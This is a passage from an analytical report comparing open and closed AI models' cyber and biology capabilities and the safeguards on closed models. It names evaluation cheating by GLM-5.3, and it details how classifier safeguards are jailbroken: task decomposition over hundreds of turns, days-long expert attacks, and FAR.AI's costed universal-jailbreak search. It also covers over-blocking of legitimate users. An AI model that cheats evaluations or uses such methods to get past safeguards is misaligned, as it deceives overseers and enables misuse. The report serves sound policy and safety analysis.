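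Measurements of general ability give similar numbers. Mozilla also found that Chinese open models trail by about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. AISI had earlier cited outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning with photographs of IKEA furniture.

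It is unclear whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in other skills. Epoch estimates a longer lag in cyber than in general ability, but the two estimates cover different months and models. CAISI tested one model, GLM-5.2, on both and found a shorter lag in cyber, where it matched a closed model from February. In overall ability, it matched GPT-5.2, from December. Which lag is longer may depend mostly on which skills each developer is training for.

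The evidence that the lag is shrinking is also mixed. AISI's figure for the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months within a year, while Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the best models solve nearly every task in an old set, the models behind them appear to catch up.

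AISI's trend is somewhat exposed to this problem, because AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare new models with older ones. But when AISI repeated the test with all 96 tasks and a budget 20 times as large, each open model still matched the same closed models. The gap therefore probably did narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, although the trend includes only a few open models in each period.

Closed frontier models have also improved. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), up from Fable 5.1's 166 in October. That eight-point gain is as large as the average gap between the best open and closed models in the first five months of the year. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.4 came out after all of these measurements.

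### Where averages understate the gap

The hardest tasks are usually a small part of a test, so an average score can hide a large gap on them. Of AISI's 70 short tasks, 43 are at the level of someone with a technical background or up to about three years' experience in cybersecurity, and only 8 need a decade or more. If two models did equally well on the other 62 tasks, but one solved all 8 expert tasks and the other solved none, their averages would differ by only 11 percentage points. AISI checked for this and found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Kimi K3, however, never achieved arbitrary code execution, and its ExploitBench score did not show this.

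Open models may also be weaker than their public benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI points to evidence that they do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. CAISI's software engineering results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on a well-known public benchmark, but they scored 42% and 78% on CAISI's private one. The private benchmark is also harder, which could explain part of the difference. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private benchmark.

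A model can also reach a correct answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 had reached some correct answers by cheating. The cheating occurred in evaluations separate from the 13 attack scenarios, so it doesn't cast doubt on the model's three successes there. But it is a reason to distrust high scores reported by anyone who didn't check how the model got its answers.

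### Where weak elicitation overstates it

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, through better instructions, tools, extra attempts or further training. Testers who do little of it will underestimate a model. If they underestimate open models more than closed ones, they will overestimate the lag. AISI says it probably slightly underestimated the open models' maximum capability, because it didn't look for adjustments specific to each one.

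These adjustments can change a model's score. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt Z.ai supplied. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and break up a task) raised success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40%. Better scaffolds also help closed models, so they shorten the measured lag only when the open model had been tested with a worse scaffold than the closed one.

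Refusals had little effect on these results. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's tests, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by retrying.

Repeated attempts make more difference. If Kimi K3's true success rate on network attacks is one in ten, someone who runs it ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. For an attacker who can fail without consequences, K3 is then closer to the best closed models than its single-attempt success rate suggests. Retrying helps less on a defended network, because failed attempts may alert the defenders.

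Further training is the largest source of error in the published lags. In July, AISI and CAISI measured GLM-5.2 roughly as Z.ai had released it, and by August Z.ai's post-training had more than doubled the same base model's ExploitBench score. These lags are still a reasonable guide to what most attackers can do with a downloaded open model. But a state or a well-funded criminal group might be able to do such training itself, and the lag for them could be considerably shorter.

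## What closed and open models add in biology

Researchers can simulate a whole cyberattack to measure how far a model gets, but they can't safely do the same with a biological weapon, so they have to estimate the danger indirectly. According to Zhang's paper on threat actors, they mainly use automated tests, expert probing, and trials that compare people who have AI help with people who don't. The paper calls this kind of evaluation immature, partly because testers often reveal little about their methods. Withholding these details may keep dangerous ideas from spreading, but it also makes the results hard to check or compare.

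This makes it harder to check whether O < T ≤ C, the condition for closed models to be the binding case. Developers and outside testers publish results for the leading closed models, so there is a good deal of evidence on C, the full ability of the best one. There is much less evidence on O, the ability of the best unprotected model, and T, the required level, is uncertain for every kind of attacker.

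### What developers have found in their own models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) traces the decision partly to Anthropic's own trials, in which the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology. Both companies acted as a precaution and had not established that their models had crossed their own thresholds for severe risk.

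By August 2026 Anthropic was more definite, saying in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its assessments show the model could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

The announcement doesn't describe those assessments, so it gives outsiders little to check. But Anthropic has acted on its conclusion. It let Fable 5 answer far more everyday questions about health and basic biology, while still sending questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research, except through the vetted access it is developing. A company that only wanted to advertise its model's abilities would be unlikely to turn away those researchers.

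Much of the published evidence comes from beneficial work. In the viral-shell test mentioned earlier, Anthropic used unpublished candidates from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They beat the specialised protein models by reasoning alone, without training for the task. This is good but limited evidence of dual-use ability. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and a model that can predict it may be far from being able to design a dangerous virus.

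Anthropic's results in drug design are better evidence of how much an expert can gain. The company's protein designers did some parts of the work about ten times faster with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. With design software but no human help, the model matched or beat skilled human operators, and 9 of the 14 proteins it worked on yielded strong drug candidates.

OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, also does very well on tests of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists with PhDs, about the practical know-how that laboratory work requires. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gives the model a score of about 61%, against 21.6% for experts. This was only three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on two other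 biology tests, so SecureBio saw no step change in ability. SecureBio tested a version with the biological classifiers switched off and left out questions the model refused. The score therefore measures C, not how much help an attacker could get from the public version (S).

Experts found the same model weaker at coming up with new threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version without safeguards and reported that it struggled to combine known ideas into creative or novel threats. However, they deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge, so the exercise is weak evidence of what an expert could get with detailed prompts. OpenAI also tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out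 by itself, but said it did not yet know what result would count as worrying, so it has not yet set T for that ability.

### Trials of people with and without AI

Uplift depends on what a person can do with a model, while test scores measure only what the model knows. At least four trials from 2025 and 2026 compared people who could use AI models with people who had only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran one on computers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one in a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a third, by AISI. Anthropic ran the fourth with trained biologists and published it in the system card (a safety report) for Mythos Preview.

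| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Non-experts | Writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure | 4.7 times the odds of success |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems | 4.2 times the odds of a correct answer |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |
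| Anthropic | 33 biologists with PhD-level training | Writing plans for dual-use work | Average score of 0.64, against 0.37 |

AI clearly helped people with written work, and it made no clear difference to whether novices could finish the work in a laboratory.

The fourfold rise in the odds of success on written work is a slightly smaller rise in the success rate, because odds compare successes with failures. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time.

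On most of the tests, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with AI help, so the novices were not getting everything they could from it. They also gained nothing on one long virology problem, where the group with AI scored 53% and the group without it 58%. The researchers think this was because both groups received the key scientific paper. If so, part of the uplift in the other tests came from help finding the right information, which a weaker model with web search might provide nearly as well.

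The same trial gives a rough idea of how well safeguards worked in mid-2025. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. This suggests that S was not far below C for this sort of question, though it doesn't prove that participants got the most dangerous answers. Developers have since added stronger classifiers.

### The laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work through five tasks that together modelled producing a virus.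 They had no instructor, and the people who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five without it. The AI group did better on smaller measures. In the most basic core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 points where the researchers tracked progress. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the method after the trial.

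AI may still have helped novices. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few people finishing in either group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper end of the range suggests that mid-2025 models did not triple novices' success at a typical task, since the trial would then probably have produced a higher estimate.

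Some of what held the novices back may not last. The models often gave them wrong technical details for one of the tasks, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Other problems seem more likely to persist. People who used AI more didn't do better at the basic task, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because watching someone do delicate work teaches more than reading about it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models, better tools and more practised users could raise the figure.

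### Why trained attackers may gain more than novices

Novices may be the wrong people to test. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an attack needs both a sound plan and the skill to carry it out, and that AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 60%. A novice who could carry out a sound plan 1% of the time goes from a 0.2% chance of success to 0.6%. A trained team that could do it half the time goes from 10% to 30%. With 75 participants in each group, a trial of novices would most likely produce no successes, while a trial of trained teams would produce about 7 without AI and 22 with it.

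Trained people can also use a model better. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask precise follow-up questions, while novices may not know what they are missing.

Trials of written work suggest that experts can gain from AI, though it adds little if a trained team already has a sound plan. In Anthropic's trial, biologists with AI scored much higher than those without it, although the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. OpenAI ran a similar trial with GPT-4 in early 2024, with 50 experts and 50 students. Average accuracy was higher with the model by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The gap between the two trials' results could reflect two years of progress in models, though the tasks and scoring also differed.

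No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists, which is a serious gap because they are the people most likely to turn a good plan into a working result. In explaining why it widened Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic specifically mentions well-resourced malicious actors and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those programmes already employ specialists, so AI would matter only if it sped up or improved their work.

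### Materials and hands-on skill

Some people think none of this matters much, because the hard part of making a biological weapon is physical. CSIS points out that an AI model can give sophisticated advice but cannot supply biological materials or do the experiments. The laboratory trial supports this view for novices. It may even have made their job too easy, since Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which a real novice would have to connect.

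If physical barriers are always decisive, C is below T for any model that only gives advice, and closed models are not the binding case.

CSIS replies that different attackers lack different things. A novice with no laboratory is still far from being able to cause harm, however good the advice. A well-equipped laboratory or a technically capable insider already has the materials and skills, so advice could supply what is missing. CSIS's example is an August 2026 study in which researchers used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The AI did something new, but the project also needed expert researchers, synthetic DNA and a lot of laboratory screening.

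The objection is therefore strong for novices and much weaker for trained teams. It also depends on physical barriers staying in place. Automated laboratories could weaken them by letting a model do more of the work, and governments can strengthen them. The US has a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, but CSIS notes that an update due in August 2025 is still unfinished.

### How much open models offer

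The condition held most clearly in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI published its worst-case study of gpt-oss a month after the decision on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI trained the open model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web, but the model still fell short of the "High" level in biology. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. If T is OpenAI's threshold, the best open models were below it that summer, and a closed model was at or near it.

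That was more than a year ago, and open models have improved a lot since. The nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because a slightly weaker model that helps with everything may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses.

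Whether he is right depends on T, since a model below the level an attack requires does not make the attack possible, even if it never refuses a request. The lack of refusals is the less important half of SaferAI's finding, because users can remove an open model's refusals.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. Other Chinese open models answered even more often. But CAISI measured only whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted the same as a correct one. Its general science tests give some idea of accuracy. On a set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, GPT-5.5 79% and Mythos Preview 83%. The gaps are small, but the problems also cover physics and chemistry and have little to do with the practical knowledge that a weapon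 would require.

A small informal comparison suggests that open models can already match a fairly recent closed one on ordinary research questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes a researcher giving several models the same harmless question about a laboratory method used with patient samples. A colleague with expertise in the subject wrote the question and graded the answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and an updated DeepSeek V4-Pro each got 85%, Claude Opus 5 got 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The open models may have scored higher only because they were allowed to think for longer, since Kimi K3 also got 75% at the same effort setting as Opus 5.

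One question proves very little, but the comparison with Opus 5 is interesting because Anthropic sends Fable 5's dual-use biology questions to that model. Anthropic evidently considers Opus 5's help with most of those questions acceptable, although it has long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons on its other models too. If Kimi K3 is about as good as Opus 5 across biology, open models are just below the level at which Anthropic thinks broad blocking becomes necessary. Opus 5.5, which came out by late September, already has stronger safeguards because Anthropic considers it more capable.

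No one has published an estimate, in months, of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology alone. The closest is SaferAI's "few months", which covers biology and cyber together. AISI's figure of four to seven months is for cyber, as is the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI.

Such an estimate would be hard to make with the existing tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that the best models already get nearly everything right on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, so these tests can no longer measure how far open models lag. Models can still score somewhat higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it would be more useful for comparing the best open models, fine-tuned for biology, with closed models without safeguards. Even then, it would measure the lag in answering questions, which could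 differ from the lag in helping someone do the work.

On this evidence, closed models are probably still the binding case for at least some trained attackers. Anthropic judges its best model to be above the dangerous level, and no one has published evidence that an open model has reached it. But closed models may be only one generation ahead, and no one has measured the gap well. It is less clear whether any model has reached the level required for novices.

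### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Filtering the training data is the one safeguard that might survive the release of a model's weights. If a developer removes documents about dangerous biology before training, an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, while methods for making a model forget can withstand only several hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, so the safeguard had little effect on the models' ordinary users.

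In the same experiments, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool found it. This is a large weakness, because it means filtering protects less against a trained team that already has the relevant papers than against an attacker who has only the model.

Filtering may also work less well for larger models. The models tested were small by current standards, and a frontier model might be able to work out some of what the filter removed from the general biology that remains. The viral-shell test is a reason for concern because Anthropic's models did well at a task they had not been trained to do. Removing documents about weapons would leave most of that general reasoning ability in place, and removing enough biology to prevent it would make the model much less useful to doctors and researchers.

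To lower O, filtering would also have to work for all of the most capable open models, and it did not work for gpt-oss.

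## How safeguards on closed models work and what it costs to defeat them

As long as closed models are the binding case, their safeguards have to keep the ability an attacker can get out of the models (S) below the level the attack requires (T).

### The path of a request

Anthropic has trained Fable 5 to refuse requests to write ransomware, but unusual wording can sometimes get past that training, so classifiers also check the exchange.

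Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains how this screening works for hacking. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to run a second language model on every request.

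The classifiers also check answers, because a disguised request may seem innocent while the answer is plainly dangerous. On long tasks, evidence builds up as the model works. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. No one tried to evade the safeguards in these runs, so they show only that the classifiers recognise undisguised hacking. The testing firm 10a Labs found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation as well as to risky keywords.

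When the classifiers flag a request, the system either blocks the answer or switches to a weaker model and tells the user. For Fable 5.2, the current version, the weaker model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic had a separate concern about requests for help with building rival frontier models. At first it secretly made Fable 5's answers to these requests worse, but it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When the fallback is visible, attackers learn that they need to try something else, but honest users also know which model is answering them.

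OpenAI similarly layers refusal training, classifiers and later checks for misuse, so no single layer has to be perfect. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one harmful request in a thousand would get through all of them. Real layers do worse, because a disguise that gets past one is more likely to get past the next.

### Safety margins and kinds of jailbreak

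Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of a security professional's job but also of a real attack.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, mostly help defenders.
- Benign uses include fixing known flaws and analysing logs.

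Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two groups and allow benign work. It also has them deliberately block a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between what they allow and what they block. If Anthropic sets that boundary well within the range of harmless requests, a request wrongly allowed near it is still unlikely to be dangerous.

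Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from within the safety margin, so the attacker gets past the classifier but gains little. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

People can therefore disagree about whether someone has really broken a model. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). At the end of June, Anthropic described every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor, including the bypass found by Amazon researchers. Anthropic was judging its own product, but critics can see from its categories what they would have to demonstrate.

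Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because serious harm usually takes more than one answer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies describes them as a way to carry out harmful processes that need many interactions with a model. Without one, an attacker who needs 50 blocked answers might need dozens of narrow jailbreaks, and every failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice.

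This is less reassuring when the attacker is skilled. A trained biologist who is missing one piece of a plan may need only one narrow jailbreak. On Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from none to critical, a narrow jailbreak scores low for breadth, but the company can raise the final rating if a single output is dangerous enough.

Preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible, so Anthropic aims to make those that remain "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. According to the system card, Anthropic expects the cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

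Several days is not long for a government or a well-funded criminal group, so Anthropic still has to notice a successful jailbreak in time. This approach suits hacking better than biology, because criminal hackers often need to attack many targets to make money, while one successful biological attack could be catastrophic.

### Attempts to break Fable 5

Anthropic's best-known evidence for its safeguards is a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. At launch, the company said that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Details in the system card weaken this evidence. Participants in the public contest attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single, relatively simple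 task. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

Participants couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, could do both. It could also break a task into harmless-looking pieces over as many as 400 turns. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do, so the safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, caused most of the failures.

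AISI made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. They were still improving the method when Fable 5 launched. AISI warned against treating the time taken as a measure of robustness, because much of that time went into adapting its methods to long tasks.

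The firm Trajectory Labs tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's and needed five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak so that the model would exploit a flaw in Firefox. Researchers have also published automated methods for attacking classifiers, but about five days' work with one of them produced no universal jailbreak.

These results suggest that experts could get individual dangerous answers from Fable 5 within hours or days, but would struggle to get a whole attack from it. This is roughly what Anthropic aimed for, and it fits a longer trend. By late 2025, AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but for some kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.

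All these tests of Fable 5 were about hacking, so they reveal little about its biology classifiers.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, compared the safeguards on four companies' models by running the same attacks on each. Tests by a single developer can't provide this comparison. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacks, which combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, taken mostly from public sources. A computer assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

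The researchers tested the combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the full set in at least one domain.

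| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost is what FAR.AI spent running random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found none for the other two models, so it calculated a lower limit on the cost. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, and the limit is the cost of finding a jailbreak that rare. A bigger test with no successes would have given a higher limit, so the $14,000 doesn't show how strong the two models' safeguards are or which model's are stronger.

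The cost for the weaker models also depends on how it is estimated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts it at $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber. The technical report also gives a stricter estimate that counts near-duplicate jailbreaks as one find and requires the attacker to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. This raises the cyber costs to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but doesn't change the ranking.

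### What the dollar figures leave out

The figures cover only the developer's charges for using the model. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude the cost of building it, the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught. About one in 16 random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and the first round alone used 40 harmful requests per combination. Finding one universal jailbreak this way would take more than 600 harmful requests on Grok 4.5 and more than 2,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer that watches its traffic might close the account before the attacker finds one.

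A skilled attacker could do much better than random search. More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI also tested only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. Its head, Adam Gleave, says it deliberately didn't run the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

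A model can pass FAR.AI's test and still give a persistent attacker a lot of help. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 either, but Anthropic's automated attacker, which could adapt and retry, got the model to complete 57% of the hacking tasks. The two results don't contradict each other, because some of those tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

FAR.AI didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were correct. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it reliably got specific, relevant answers to harmful requests, even if those answers contained serious mistakes. Jailbreaks have sometimes made models less capable, although Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that this effect disappears as models improve. The test also used ordinary chat rather than long tasks with tools, so it is weak evidence about using a jailbroken model to run a whole cyberattack.

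Biology is the most important exception. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and the expert's combinations produced none for Grok 4.5. This is easy to miss because FAR.AI's announcement describes the $58 attack as getting harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain.

But FAR.AI's automated grader could have missed some universal biology jailbreaks. People who checked a sample of answers found that it had missed a third of the successful attacks in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would have scored only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. All four models were probably still harder to break in biology than in cyber,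 but the gap may be smaller than the results suggest.

### The weakest closed model

An attacker who can't break Fable 5 can try another company's model. If several closed models are above T, S is the most an attacker can get out of any of them, and the cost of an attack depends on whichever is cheapest to break.

In July, the cheapest model to break was Grok 4.5, at $58. If Anthropic had made Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break, the lowest price would still have been $58. If Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, had matched Fable 5's safeguards, the lowest price would have risen only to $278, the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would have passed $14,000 only if SpaceXAI and Google had both improved their safeguards. The binding case is therefore a group of companies, and overall protection is only as good as the weakest safeguards among them.

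The group includes only companies whose models are above T. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5 came out, its underlying model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker who needed that level of skill couldn't get it by jailbreaking a weaker model, however easy the jailbreak was. A developer with a large lead can therefore limit some kinds of misuse on its own for a while.

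That period ends as soon as any company with poor safeguards reaches the same level, and a closed rival may do that before an open-weight developer does. The four-to-seven-month cyber lag that AISI measured in mid-2026 is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long the leader's safeguards can prevent misuse.

Which company has the weakest safeguards can also change quickly. In August, F5 (2026), which sells security products, ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last among the models it had tested. In a later version of its rankings, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High was third, ahead of Fable 5.1. F5 uses its own attacks and scoring, so Grok 4.7 might still fail FAR.AI's test, but the July results are not a reliable guide to Grok's current safeguards.

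Newer models are not always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert had found in Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four domains it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Most of the evidence on the current leading models comes from their developers. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra itself refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But failures are now more dangerous because, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. This means that with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

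FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model's 59% score in OpenAI's own tests means it complied with about two-fifths of the requests. OpenAI probably used stronger attacks, but the classifiers around the model may also have blocked much of what it would have answered.

Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that doesn't rule out one at the next severity level down. The company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are equally robust. FAR.AI ran its July test before Google released Gemini 4, so the results can't show whether Google has caught up.

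FAR.AI argues that companies with weaker safeguards could catch up without new research, because other developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. On this basis, it has set a minimum standard, a set of common attacks that every frontier model should withstand. The standard targets the companies where improvement would help most, though passing it wouldn't prove that a model is secure.

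### The cost of blocking harmless requests

Strong safeguards also hinder legitimate users. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Because attackers are rare, nearly all of these sessions would have belonged to people with no harmful purpose. For example, if 100 in every million sessions came from attackers, and the classifiers flagged 50,000 sessions (5%) including all 100 of those, the other 49,900 flagged sessions would have come from legitimate users.

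The burden of these safeguards fell mainly on people working in a few fields, especially biology, where Fable 5 at first blocked almost every question. The blocking also made the model harder to assess. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in every independent evaluation it covered, Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, so some published scores partly reflect a weaker model.

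Anthropic defends the broad blocking as a way to release the model sooner. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology or hacking.

A developer can reduce false positives (harmless requests that the classifiers block) by shrinking the safety margin, which lets more borderline requests through, or by training a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones. In August, Anthropic worked with outside experts to rewrite the rules that its biology classifier learns from, then retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the company gave no figures for how many the classifier misses.

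Progress on cybersecurity has been less steady. The classifier that Anthropic added before restoring access to Fable 5 in July flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, but it still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Pogorelec reports that in early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

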